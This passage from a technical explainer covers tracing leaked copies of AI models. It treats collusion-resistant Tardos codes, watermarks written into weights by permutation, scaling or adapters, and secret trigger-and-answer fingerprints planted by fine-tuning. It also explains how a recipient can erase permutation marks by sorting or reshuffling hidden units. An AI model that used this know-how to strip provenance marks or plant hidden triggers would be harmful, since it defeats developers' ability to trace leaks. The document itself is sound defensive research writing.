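Position 2 is the most damaging to the colluders. Both have a 1 there, which only a fifth of recipients would have, and they can't remove it because their copies agree. At position 5, the hospital has the rarer symbol, but luckily for the hospital, the pair uses the laboratory's symbol, so the hospital loses 2 points.

With a threshold of 3, the developer would accuse the laboratory. The hospital would escape with exactly the same score as the innocent firm.

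Six positions are too few to justify an accusation. An innocent recipient's score has a standard deviation of about 2.4 at that length, so a score of 3.17 could easily be luck. A usable code has hundreds or thousands of positions.

### How long the code has to be

A single leaker who copies their own string gains 2/π, or about 0.64, per position on average. A coalition gains the same 0.64 per position between all its members, whichever symbols they choose. This follows from the way Tardos distributed the biases. Suppose *x* of the *c* members have a 1 at some position and the leaked copy has a 1 there. Averaged over the possible biases, and ignoring the small cutoff at the ends, the contribution to the coalition's combined score is

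(1/π) ∫ d/d*p* [*p*^*x* (1 − *p*)^(*c* − *x*)] d*p*, taken from *p* = 0 to 1.

The integral is the difference between the values of the bracket at the two ends. If some members have a 1 and others a 0, the bracket is zero at both ends, so the members' gains and losses cancel. If they all have a 1, the result is 1/π, and positions where they all have a 0 add another 1/π. The coalition can decide which members look guilty, but it can't reduce the total, which comes from the positions where it has no choice.

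This also explains why the length depends on the square of the coalition. After *m* positions the average member has a score of 2*m*/(π*c*). An innocent score behaves roughly like a bell curve, and to keep the chance of accusing any of *n* innocent recipients below ε, the threshold must be about √(2*m* ln(*n*/ε)). The average colluder reaches it when

*m* = (π²/2) × *c*² × ln(*n*/ε) ≈ 4.93 × *c*² × ln(*n*/ε).

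Rigorous proofs required longer codes at first. Tardos used a constant of 100 rather than 4.93. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, treated the numbers in his proof as adjustable. They found that 85 was enough under comparable conditions, and that the code could be about a quarter of its original length if the distributor tolerated more missed leakers. Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, applied the same approach to the symmetric score. They proved that 23.79 works for any coalition of two or more, and that the constant approaches 4.93 as coalitions grow.

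For 1,000 recipients and a one-in-a-thousand chance of accusing anybody innocent, ln(*n*/ε) is 13.8. The formula then gives these numbers of positions:

| Largest coalition | Constant 100 | Constant 85 | Constant 23.79 | Constant π²/2 (proved only for large coalitions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,527 | 4,698 | 1,315 | 273 |
| 3 | 12,434 | 10,569 | 2,959 | 614 |
| 5 | 34,539 | 29,358 | 8,217 | 1,705 |

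Sources disagree on whether Tardos's own proof covers coalitions this small. Škorić and colleagues say it starts at seven members, while Laarhoven and de Weger say two. The 23.79 column is the relevant one for a distributor today because it has a proof for every size shown.

The distributor can shorten the code further by accepting a higher chance of catching nobody. Laarhoven and de Weger give the example of a million recipients, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false accusation and an even chance of catching no one in the coalition. The constant falls from 23.79 to 10.89, so a code against two colluders needs 903 positions instead of about 1,970. Film studios can accept this risk because, as Škorić and colleagues observe, they can collect evidence from many leaked works, but the risk would be greater for a developer with few releases.

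Adding recipients lengthens the code only slowly. Going from 1,000 recipients to a million raises the logarithm from 13.8 to 20.7, which makes the code about half as long again. Cutting the list from 1,000 to 40 shortens the code by less than a quarter. The choice of coalition size matters much more, since going from coalitions of two to coalitions of five makes the code more than six times as long. Coalition size is the number of copies pooled, not the number of people, so an organisation enrolled under three names is already a coalition of three.

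The code also has to be longer to tolerate damage to the marks. If fine-tuning flips a fraction *f* of the symbols at random, each flip reverses the sign of the score at that position, and the leaker's expected total is multiplied by 1 − 2*f*. The spread of innocent recipients' scores stays the same. To separate the leaker from them as clearly as before, the code has to be 1/(1 − 2*f*)² times as long, about 1.6 times for 10 per cent damage and 2.8 times for 20 per cent.

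The length of code that fits depends on the content and the marking method. Škorić and colleagues cite a rate of about seven bits per minute for video, so a two-hour film carries about 840 bits, and a code with 8,217 positions would need nearly 20 hours. A model with billions of weights has far more numbers to work with, but Fernandez and colleagues' method can put 256 bits in a 32-layer model, less than a fifth of what the 23.79 formula requires against two colluders among 1,000 recipients.

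### Why no code can be much shorter

Tardos also proved that, for reasonable error rates, no code can be shorter than his by more than a constant factor. A simple attack makes this plausible. At each position, the *c* members of a coalition pick one of themselves at random and use that member's symbol. Each member then determines only about one symbol in *c*, so the leaked string's rate of agreement with that member's codeword exceeds chance by an amount on the order of 1/*c*. Detecting an excess that small takes about *c*² positions, whatever the scoring method.

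*On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010) reaches the same conclusion using information theory. It models the problem as a game between the distributor and the coalition, and shows that the information each position can carry about the culprits is inversely proportional to the square of the coalition's size. For very large coalitions, Tardos's distribution of biases is the distributor's best choice, and the random-member attack is the coalition's best reply.

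In that limit each position carries 1/(2 ln 2 × *c*²) bits. Identifying one of *n* recipients takes log₂ *n* bits, so the code needs at least about 2*c*² ln *n* positions. Laarhoven and de Weger give the minimum constant as 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, with a natural logarithm, but this factor seems to belong with a base-2 logarithm, which would make the constant 2. Either way, 4.93 is within a factor of four of the best possible.

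Better scoring can close the remaining gap. Laarhoven's *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* (2014) constructs scores that reach the theoretical limit in many of the settings it considers. It also distinguishes fast "simple" decoders, which score each recipient separately as in the example above, from slow "joint" decoders, which score whole groups. Joint decoders can use evidence that appears only when several codewords are considered together. Among 1,000 recipients there are 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check quickly, but more than eight trillion groups of five. Since the distributor scores recipients only after a leak, it can issue the code now and use a better decoder later, if it has kept the biases and codewords.

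### More than two symbols

A position can hold more than two symbols if the distributor can make more than two versions of that part of the content. In the 2007 paper, Skoric and colleagues calculated that three symbols shorten the code by 35 per cent and ten symbols by 80 per cent. Ten symbols come naturally to an image classifier with ten possible labels, where each position of the code is a trigger and each symbol is the label that a recipient's copy gives in reply. (Another approach gives each trigger to a random subset of recipients, which is in effect a binary code.)

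The saving depends on a strict form of the marking assumption, under which a coalition can use only symbols that its members hold. In a looser form, the members can write any symbol wherever their copies differ, or make the position unreadable. The two forms are equivalent for a two-symbol code, because a coalition whose copies differ already has both symbols, and the distributor can treat an unreadable position as a 0 or a 1. With ten symbols, however, two colluders may be able to write all ten at a position where the strict form would allow them only two. For example, they can average their two weights to get a value that neither of them received.

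Under the strict form, codes with larger alphabets can trace colluders without error. The proof that errors are unavoidable relies on a majority symbol at each position, and three recipients with three different symbols have no majority. Škorić and colleagues describe several codes that always identify a colluder and never accuse an innocent recipient. One of them handles coalitions of only two. Another, from the work on pay television, needs 2*c*² symbols at each position for a coalition of *c* recipients, or 50 for a coalition of five. A third needs almost as many symbols as there are positions. Video systems can usually handle at most 16. To use the 50-symbol code on a model, the distributor would have to make 50 versions of each marked part, all of which worked in any combination. The guarantee would also fail if a merged model produced a symbol that no colluder had. A binary code with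 a small, known error rate is therefore the safer choice for marks in weights.

### Why the code is only sure to find one colluder

No code can guarantee that every colluding recipient will be identified. If five recipients pool their copies but take every symbol from one copy, the leaked string contains no information about the other four recipients. Naor and Pinkas make the same point about pirate decoders, whose keys may all have come from a single traitor.

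The proof that Tardos codes catch at least one colluder works by adding up the coalition's scores. If the total for a coalition of *c* members is more than *c* times the threshold, the average score is above the threshold, so at least one member's score must be too. The other members' scores may fall on either side of it. A coalition that mixes its copies evenly exposes its members about equally, and the distributor may catch several of them, while an uneven mixture protects some at the expense of the rest. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, the first paper to use Tardos codes for a model's answers, accepts this "catch-one" goal in the hope that one name will be enough to obtain access to the weights, where a separate mark can reveal the remaining colluders.

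The guarantee of catching someone holds only for coalitions no larger than the distributor planned for, and only under the marking assumption. The protection for innocent recipients holds for coalitions of any size, even if they broke the marking assumption. Laarhoven and de Weger's proof relies on little more than the fact that an innocent recipient's codeword was drawn independently of the string found in the leak. If a merged model gives symbols that none of the colluders had, the colluders' scores fall and the distributor may miss them, but innocent recipients' scores still average zero.

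*ZK-Trace* makes practical use of this. Its false-accusation limit applies to whatever string the investigator recovers, even one full of errors, and the errors don't have to be independent. With the limit set at one in a thousand per investigation, the scheme traced 712 of 720 mixtures of two recipients' copies and accused nobody innocent. The mark in its weights has 512 positions for ten recipients and two colluders, while the 23.79 formula gives 877. A distributor can therefore use a shorter code than the general proofs require and still protect innocent recipients, if it calculates the threshold for the case at hand and tests how often the code fails to trace a coalition.

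The protection depends on keeping the codewords secret. Colluders who have seen an innocent recipient's codeword can pick that recipient's symbols wherever their own copies differ. The leaked string is then no longer independent of that codeword, so the calculated error rate no longer applies.

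## Making distinct copies that behave alike, and what they cost

With 1,000 recipients, a binary code that withstands two colluders has about 1,300 positions. The distributor has to write a different string of that length into each copy and still give everyone practically the same model. It can change the weights very slightly, or rearrange them so that the network does the same calculation in a different order.

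### Nudging the weights

The older method, projection embedding, changes the weights. Fernandez and colleagues trace it to a 2017 paper by Uchida and colleagues. The distributor chooses some of the model's weights and generates a secret matrix of random numbers, with one row for each bit. To read a bit, the distributor multiplies the chosen weights by the numbers in that bit's row and adds up the results. A positive total means 1 and a negative total means 0.

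Suppose the chosen weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, and the row is +1, +1, −1. The total is 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the bit is 0. To write a 1 instead, the distributor moves each weight by 0.15 in whichever direction raises the total. The weights become 0.45, −0.05 and 0.35, and the total becomes 0.05.

Those changes are large only because there are three weights. With *N* weights of typical size σ and a row of random signs, the total is usually around σ√*N*, while moving every weight by δ in the right direction shifts the total by *N*δ. A change of about σ/√*N* per weight is therefore enough to flip a bit. For a million weights, that is a thousandth of their typical size. Writing *m* bits takes changes of about σ√(*m*/*N*), because the changes for different bits partly cancel out. A large model can therefore hold a long code with only small changes to each weight. A 1,315-bit codeword would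 change a million weights by roughly 3.6 per cent of their typical size, or 100 million weights by 0.4 per cent.

In practice, the distributor makes the changes by training the model a little further with an extra penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ log(1 + e^(−*sᵢtᵢ*)).

Here *tᵢ* is the total for bit *i*, and *sᵢ* is +1 if that bit should be 1 and −1 if it should be 0. The penalty is close to zero when a total has the right sign and is well away from zero, and it grows as the total moves the wrong way. The ordinary loss maintains the model's performance, and λ sets the balance between that loss and the penalty. *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2019 method, DeepMarks, that combined this kind of training with a collusion-resistant code to mark each user's copy.

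The distributor has to repeat the training for every recipient. Fernandez and colleagues thought this infeasible for large models with many users, and the largest language model in the earlier work they reviewed had only about 300 million weights. The method also fails if a recipient reorders the weights, because the secret row then multiplies the wrong ones and the bits come out at random.

### Rewriting a network without changing its output

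It may seem odd that anyone can reorder a network's weights without breaking it. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights and adds them up, replacing a negative total with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. For the inputs 1 and 2, three different sets of weights give the same answer:

| Copy | Weights into unit 1 | Weights into unit 2 | Hidden values | Weights out | Output |
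|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1 | 2, −0.5 | 5, 1 | 4, 6 | 4×5 + 6×1 = 26 |
| Units swapped | 2, −0.5 | 3, 1 | 1, 5 | 6, 4 | 6×1 + 4×5 = 26 |
| Unit 1 doubled, then halved | 6, 2 | 2, −0.5 | 10, 1 | 2, 6 | 2×10 + 6×1 = 26 |

In the second copy, the units have changed places and taken their outgoing weights with them. In the third, the first unit's incoming weights are twice as large and its outgoing weight is half as large. The three copies agree on every input, not just this one. (The scaling factor has to be positive, or it would change which totals become zero.)

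Giving one recipient the original order of the units and another the swapped order encodes one bit. A layer of a large language model has thousands of hidden units, which can be arranged in an enormous number of orders.

In October 2023, Fernandez and colleagues, at Meta and the French research institute Inria, used this freedom to mark models of up to 70 billion weights. They knew of no earlier work at that scale. Their test models were versions of Meta's LLaMA, a transformer, which is a stack of layers with two blocks each. The attention block works out which earlier words bear on the current one, and the feed-forward block processes the result. The method has three kinds of rewrite:

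- **Permutation** reorders the hidden units of a feed-forward block, or the parallel "heads" of an attention block, along with the weights that lead in and out of them.
- **Scaling** uses the normalisation step before each block, which multiplies every number by a learned gain. The distributor multiplies the gains by random factors between 0.1 and 10, and divides the matching rows of the next matrix by the same factors.
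- **Paired matrices** alter how attention compares words. The model multiplies a "query" vector *q* by a "key" vector *k* to score how well they match. If the distributor multiplies the query weights by an invertible matrix *P* and makes the opposite change to the key weights, the score becomes (*qP*)(*P*⁻¹*k*ᵀ) = *qk*ᵀ, as before.

On LLaMA, *P* can only rotate or scale certain pairs of numbers in the queries and keys, because the model records each word's position by rotating those same pairs. Fernandez (2025) adds in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* that some newer models normalise their queries and keys, which also affects how a distributor can use paired matrices. The distributor must therefore work out which rewrites are safe for each new architecture.

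To mark a copy, the distributor

1. draws 2^*k* random rewrites for each block in advance, and numbers them;
2. splits the recipient's codeword into chunks of *k* bits; and
3. uses each chunk as the number of the rewrite to apply to one block.

To read the mark, the distributor needs the original weights. It applies all 2^*k* rewrites to each original block and finds which result is closest to the leaked block. The number of that rewrite gives the block's *k* bits. Fine-tuning or pruning moves the leaked weights slightly away from the right candidate, but the differences from a wrong candidate are much larger because each weight is compared with an unrelated one. The distributor has to keep the original secret, since a recipient who could obtain an unmarked copy would leak that instead.

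The example that gives 256 bits for a 32-layer model has 16 possible rewrites per choice. Fernandez and colleagues used 256 rewrites per choice in their experiments, so each choice carried one byte. With all three kinds of rewrite, the smallest model held five bytes per layer, for a total of 160 bytes. This is 1,280 bits, slightly fewer than the 1,315 needed for the code against two colluders. At five bytes per layer, an 80-layer model with 70 billion weights would hold 3,200 bits, enough for a code against three colluders.

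They measured how often the marked seven-billion-weight model predicted a different next token from the original, and what percentage of the bytes they could still read after various changes. In the table, the figures in brackets are for a slower reading that compares whole matrices:

| Rewrite | Next tokens changed | Random noise | Quantisation to 3 bits | Half the weights pruned | Fine-tuning |
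|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.20% | 51.4 (99.6) | 72.0 (100) | 100 | 100 |
| Paired matrices | 0.18% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scaling | 0.24% | 100 | 98.1 (100) | 100 | 100 |
| All three | 1.77% | 60.8 (99.8) | 70.0 (99.4) | 100 | 100 |

Random guessing would get 0.4 per cent of the bytes right, so even the worst of these results identifies a copy easily. Most of the errors come from the quick reading, which uses only 100 rows of each matrix. The slow reading takes about 20 minutes for the seven-billion-weight model. The fine-tuning result is less certain because it comes from a single model, while the rest are averages over 100.

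Marking ran on CPUs alone. Permutation took 3.5 seconds for the 7-billion-weight model and 37 seconds for the 70-billion-weight one. The paired-matrix method was the slowest, taking 7.4 and 106 seconds respectively.

### Why a recipient can erase these marks

Fernandez and colleagues concede that a recipient who knows the method can rewrite the copy again. Suppose the distributor put a block's hidden units into order number 17 and the recipient then shuffles them at random. The distributor can work out the overall rearrangement by comparing the leaked block with the original. But any of the 256 issued orders, followed by a different shuffle in each case, could have produced that rearrangement, and all 256 are equally likely.

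A recipient can also erase the mark by sorting the hidden units, for example by the size of their first weight. Sorting turns every recipient's permuted version of a block into the same block.

Fernandez and colleagues suggest combining the three kinds of rewrite, so that someone who undoes one leaves the others in place. This helps only if the recipient doesn't know all three. A longer code doesn't help, because a single recipient can produce symbols that nobody in the coalition was given, which violates the marking assumption.

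Recipients may also have an innocent reason to reorder the weights. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) recommends reordering the weights of any model from an untrusted source, because this destroys malicious code hidden in them. The procedure moves every weight in the model. A licensee's security team that followed this advice would erase a permutation mark without knowing it was there.

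The developer could still recognise the model. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) identify models by how their internal representations change from layer to layer, and report that the method still works after reordering, fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation. Like any inherent trait, this pattern of changes identifies the model but not the recipient.

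If a mark consists only of a choice between functionally equivalent copies, any recipient who can pick another equivalent copy at random can always replace it. A mark that survives this has to alter something the replacement preserves, which generally means changing the model's behaviour a little.

### Marks that survive rewriting

Guo and colleagues, at Lenovo, accept a small change to the model's embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. They first multiply the query and key weights to get a matrix *A* that paired matrices don't change. They then choose 50 tokens at random and solve linear equations for a few numbers in each token's entry. These numbers make the product of *A* and the marked entries close to zero, but only after the entries are reordered by secret shuffles, which serve as that recipient's key. Random noise elsewhere in the table makes the marked entries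 harder for recipients to find by comparing copies.

To read the mark, the distributor first undoes any reordering by matching the leaked embedding table to the original. It then tries a recipient's key and many random shuffles on each of the 50 tokens. A token counts as a hit if the key's result is among the best 20 per cent. An unrelated key should get about ten hits, and the distributor names a recipient whose key gets at least 30.

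After fine-tuning, the right key scored a hit on roughly 80 per cent of tokens in most cases. From this, Guo and colleagues calculate that the distributor would read the mark 99.96 per cent of the time, with a 0.007 per cent chance that any wrong key among 100,000 users would also pass. For Gemma-2B, the weakest of their three models, hits fell to about 70 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 28 gives a success rate of 98.77 per cent and a false match rate of 0.2 per cent. These rates are calculated, not measured, and the calculation treats the 50 tokens as independent, which is risky because all 50 are in the same table and the same fine-tuning affects them.

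The marks had little effect on average performance. Llama 3 8B averaged 65.56 across ten benchmarks before marking, and between 65.55 and 66.06 afterwards with the multi-user version. Scores on individual benchmarks changed more, in one case from 36.8 to 39.5. The distributor could still read every mark after quantisation to 4 bits, except on Gemma-2B, where it read 84 per cent. The whole mark is in one table, which makes that table an obvious target, so Guo and colleagues plan to spread the mark over more layers.

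*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (November 2026) describes PPMoE, a scheme that marks mixture-of-experts models by influencing their routers, which choose the experts (specialised sub-networks) that handle each token. The distributor trains a bank of adapters, small sets of changes to the attention weights that come before the routers, without changing the routers or experts themselves. Each adapter represents one symbol at one position of the code. When a prompt begins with the secret trigger for that position, the adapter steers the router towards a particular, rarely used expert.

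The default code has 16 positions with four possible symbols each, so the bank holds 64 adapters. For each licensee, the distributor picks the 16 that spell out the codeword and adds them to the original weights. The resulting model is the same size and speed as the original. Making each copy requires no further training, but the adapters have to work in any combination. When training the adapters, the distributor therefore spends every second step on one adapter together with 15 others chosen at random. When the researchers left out these combined steps, they could read the full codeword in only 25 of 50 copies.

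Training the bank on a single GPU took 1.3 hours for a model with 6.9 billion weights and 2.1 hours for one with 15.7 billion. After that, a desktop computer could make a new copy of the smaller model in 0.6 seconds and of the larger one in 3.2 seconds.

Sixteen positions with four symbols allow 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, codewords. The number of experts limits how far the code can grow, because every symbol at every position needs an expert of its own within its layer:

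positions ≤ marked layers × ⌊(experts per layer − excluded experts) / symbols⌋.

The excluded experts are the ones that ordinary text uses most. Without them, OLMoE, the smallest model in the tests, has 4 × ⌊(64 − 16)/4⌋ = 48 positions, and Qwen3 has 3 × ⌊(128 − 16)/4⌋ = 84. Both are more than enough to tell licensees apart, but far fewer than the 1,315 positions of the binary code against two colluders. PPMoE is designed to make up for this by reading more information from each position. If colluders average their weights, the distributor can estimate what share of them held each symbol. The method has no such advantage if they mix their copies in some other way.

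The distributor can run the triggers on the leaked model and see which experts respond. It can also subtract the original weights from the leaked ones and calculate which adapters account for the difference. An adapter that is present should get a value near 1, and an absent one near 0. In unaltered copies, PPMoE gave values above 0.9998 for present adapters and about 0.0001 for absent ones. If the leaker has reordered or rescaled the weights, the distributor first lines them up with the original, using matrix products that these changes don't affect. The values were then at least 0.996 for present adapters and at most 0.001 for absent ones. This mark therefore stays readable after the reordering and rescaling that erase Fernandez and colleagues' marks.

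Tracing worked on every unaltered copy in tests with up to 10,000 licensees. Deleting the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers left only 69 to 77 per cent of the symbols readable from the routing, but reading the weights still recovered all of them. Fine-tuning left at least 98 per cent readable from the routing. The fine-tuning was light, at 300 steps of two examples each, and a licensee adapting a model for its own business might train for much longer.

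The adapters also have side effects. On prompts without a trigger, the marked models chose the same experts as the originals 93.6 to 95.5 per cent of the time. They kept 96.9 per cent of the original accuracy on average, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 45.7 to 38.3 per cent on a reading test, and Moonlight fell from 55.8 to 49.9 per cent on a programming test. Qwen3 improved on the reading test, from 63.8 to 67.3 per cent.

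### What a thousand copies cost

A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, so storing a separate copy for each of 1,000 recipients takes 140 terabytes. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, that is $2,800 a month, a small sum for a company that spent tens of millions of dollars on training. Security is a bigger concern, since the distributor now has a thousand more files that somebody could steal, and a thief who leaked one recipient's copy would make that recipient look guilty.

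The distributor can instead keep the original, the codewords and a secret seed, a short number from which a program can regenerate all the random rewrites. At 3,200 bits each, 1,000 codewords take up 400 kilobytes. The distributor then makes each copy on request and deletes it after sending it. At the speeds Fernandez and colleagues reported, applying all three rewrites to a 70-billion-weight model takes about 160 seconds, so 1,000 copies would take one machine about 45 hours, plus the time to read and write the files. Projection embedding would instead require 1,000 training runs, each on a model too big for the memory of a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

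Generating copies on demand works only if the program produces exactly the same file each time. Permutation moves numbers without altering them, so it is easy to repeat. Scaling and paired matrices produce new numbers that must be rounded, and a different software version may round them differently. The distributor should save the program and the seed, and record a checksum of every file it issues. It could also restrict the scaling factors to powers of two, which computers can multiply and divide by without rounding, as long as the results don't become too large or small to store.

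A third option is to borrow the two-variant method from video streaming. A block with reordered hidden units or attention heads computes the same function as the original, so any combination of blocks works. Storing two versions of each of the 160 blocks in an 80-layer model takes about 280 gigabytes and gives 160 binary positions. Those positions are enough to number the recipients but too few to resist collusion, and colluders could swap blocks as easily as the distributor.

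Delivery traffic is harder to reduce. When everyone downloads the same file, a delivery network can cache copies in data centres around the world and serve most requests from them. With 1,000 different files, each cached copy is useful to only one recipient, so nearly all of the 140 terabytes has to come from the distributor. Sending that much data over a connection of ten gigabits per second takes at least 31 hours, and the distributor has to repeat the process for every new version of the model.

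If a mark changes only part of the model, only that part has to be sent separately to each recipient, and the rest could go through an ordinary cache. Guo and colleagues' method changes only the embedding table, which in Llama 3 8B is about one gigabyte out of 16, and PPMoE leaves the experts untouched. But recipients then know which part of the file to examine. Sending the original model and the adapters separately would let the distributor cache more, but it would also give every recipient the unmarked original.

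Individually marked copies also rule out a single public checksum, a short string calculated from the file. Developers often publish one so that anyone can confirm that a download is complete and unaltered. With marked copies, every recipient needs a different checksum, which the developer can digitally sign. The signature shows that the file came from the developer, but two licensees can no longer compare checksums to confirm that they have the same model. A regulator who has tested one copy can't use a checksum to confirm that a hospital is running the same model either.

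Marking copies by permuting their hidden units gives each copy a different checksum. The developer could make the checksums match by asking recipients to sort the units before calculating them, but sorting erases the mark, so this would tell recipients how to remove it. It is safer to give the secret rewrites to a trusted auditor, who can reverse them for any copy and check the result against the original.

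### Checking that the copies are equivalent

For permutations, reversing the rewrite is also the best test of a new copy. If the result matches the original bit for bit, the program has made no mistakes. The distributor can test every copy this way before sending it out, without running the model.

Even a correct copy won't give exactly the same outputs. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Wood and Stringer measured the effect by reordering several models at random and comparing their predictions with the originals' on 500 sentences from Wikipedia. They also compared the originals with quantised versions that many people already use. The table gives the percentage of positions at which both versions ranked the same token first:

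| Change | TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) | Mistral (7 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering, worst of five trials | 98.69 | 98.61 |
| 8-bit quantisation (Q8_0) | 97.60 | 98.43 |
| 8-bit quantisation (LLM.int8) | 93.22 | 94.93 |
| 6-bit quantisation (Q6_K) | 94.60 | 95.11 |

Reordering therefore changed the top prediction less often than even the mildest quantisation. But reordered Mistral's predicted probabilities were about twice as far from the original's as the Q8_0 version's were. GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, was more sensitive to reordering, and its reordered copy had the same top token as the original 97.1 per cent of the time.

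These disagreements are several times more frequent than the 0.2 per cent that Fernandez and colleagues found for permutation. The number format may explain part of the gap, because Wood and Stringer used bfloat16, which keeps fewer significant digits than the other common 16-bit format. They also reordered more of the model.

Small differences add up in long answers, because one different token changes everything that follows. If two copies disagree on 0.2 per cent of tokens, and the disagreements are independent, about 37 per cent of 500-token answers will be identical. At 1.3 per cent, only about one in 700 will be. A distributor who compares long answers word for word will therefore conclude that good copies are faulty. A better test is to give both copies the same text and compare their predictions for each next token.

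Running the comparison at higher precision distinguishes rounding differences from marking mistakes. When Wood and Stringer ran TinyLlama with 32-bit numbers, the original and the reordered copy agreed on the top token 100.00% of the time. The largest difference between their raw scores fell from 2.3 to less than 0.001. If a copy still differs noticeably at 32 bits, the marking has gone wrong. For a 70-billion-weight model, this check needs 280 gigabytes of memory for each copy, so the distributor may prefer to check only a sample of copies.

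A safety evaluation of one functionally equivalent copy should mostly hold for the others. They compute the same function, so they share any dangerous abilities and any weaknesses that let users get around the safeguards. Average results, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, should barely change. A single result can change if the model was almost equally likely to refuse or comply, because rounding may then decide the outcome. Wood and Stringer's figures don't show how often this happens, because they come from Wikipedia sentences, which contain few requests that a model ought to refuse. The distributor could find out by running the safety tests on, say, 20 randomly rewritten copies and treating the spread of results as a margin of error.

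Marks that alter the model's behaviour need more testing. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* reports results for mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and reading, but not for safety. If adapters can lower a reading score by seven points, they might also weaken refusals, and some combinations might weaken them more than others. The distributor can't test all 4.3 billion combinations, but if it tests 300 random copies and finds none unsafe, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of copies are unsafe. Up to ten of 1,000 recipients could still receive unsafe copies, so the distributor would be wise to run at least a short safety test on every copy it issues.

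## Marks that can be read from a model's answers

Suppose the university laboratory's copy leaks to a start-up abroad, which keeps the file private, runs the model on its own servers, and sells answers through a website. The developer suspects that the service is running its model, but can only type in questions and read the replies, so it cannot read a mark in the weights.

Before distributing the copies, the developer can train each one to give prearranged answers to a different set of secret triggers. If a service later runs a leaked copy, the developer can send it the triggers and tell from the replies which copy it is using.

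### Natural, durable and harmless triggers

*Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) assumes that the host (whoever runs the stolen model as a service) has all the weights and may know that the model contains triggers, but not what they are. The host can fine-tune, quantise or prune the model, and can refuse any question that looks odd. A good trigger therefore has to read like a normal question, still work after those changes and leave the model's other answers unchanged. Ordinary users should also be very unlikely to set it off by accident.

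These conditions are hard to satisfy together. The easiest triggers to plant are strings of random tokens. They resemble nothing that users type, so teaching a model to respond to them hardly affects its other answers, and later fine-tuning on normal text hardly affects its response to them. But a host can filter them out using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) measured average perplexities of 48 and 166 for two sets of ordinary instructions. Triggers from one well-known scheme averaged 1,048, and those from another more than 11,000. A third scheme used plain English questions, which averaged 86, so a filter could not block them without also blocking ordinary instructions. However, its marks were less likely to survive further training.

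Plain questions are difficult to use as triggers because the model already gives certain answers a high probability. If the prearranged answer is a random word, training has to make that unlikely answer likely, which also damages the model's other answers. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several attempted compromises, including triggers made of tokens that were rare in the model's training data and messages hidden inside normal-looking replies.

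### Choosing an answer just outside the likely ones

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) kept the plain questions but chose the answers differently. They used a language model to write natural-sounding 16-token prompts, and for each prompt they picked a one-token answer that was unusual but still made sense.

For example, suppose the prompt ends "and the best drink to have with breakfast is", and the original model gives these probabilities for the next word:

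| Next word | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| tea | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| juice | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| water | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| milk | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| cocoa | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The distributor sets aside the most likely words until their combined probability reaches 0.8, which removes coffee, tea and juice. It then picks one of the next three at random, say cocoa. An unmarked copy would rarely give that answer, but the model already assigns it some probability, so a small change to the weights is enough to make it the most likely answer. In the experiments, the chosen answers had an average probability of 0.014 before training.

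The distributor then fine-tunes the copy on all its trigger-and-answer pairs, minimising the sum of −log *p*(answer | trigger). Two precautions keep the copy close to the original. After each training step, the distributor averages the weights with the original ones:

new weights = 0.25 × updated weights + 0.75 × original weights.

It also fills a quarter of the training data with text that the original model generated, to help preserve the copy's normal behaviour.

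Nasery and colleagues added 24,576 question-and-answer pairs to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, without significantly lowering its scores on a standard set of benchmarks. Earlier work had added at most about 100 pairs. When the pairs were plain questions with random answers, adding more than 256 noticeably damaged the model.

To test durability, they fine-tuned the marked models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. When they had planted 8,192 pairs, more than 60 per cent still worked afterwards, or about 5,000. The surviving share falls as the number of pairs rises, but the surviving total keeps growing. With 1,024 pairs, they also compared the two ways of choosing answers, with and without the precautions:

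| Answers | Precautions in training | Benchmark score | Pairs that survived fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Just outside the likely ones | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Just outside the likely ones | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The choice of answer matters more than the precautions, which raise the benchmark score by three points but reduce the number of surviving pairs by a fifth. Nasery and colleagues chose the settings with the best benchmark score. A distributor who cares mainly about tracing might prefer weaker precautions, although recipients would then get a slightly worse model.

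### Ruling out coincidence

An unrelated model might also answer "cocoa". The random choice among three words limits how often this can happen. Whatever the other model's favourite answer is, the distributor will have picked that word at most one time in three, provided that the choice was random and stays secret. If the distributor tests *M* triggers, chooses each answer from *k* candidates and claims the model when more than *m* replies match, the probability of a false claim is at most

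exp[−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/*k*)²].

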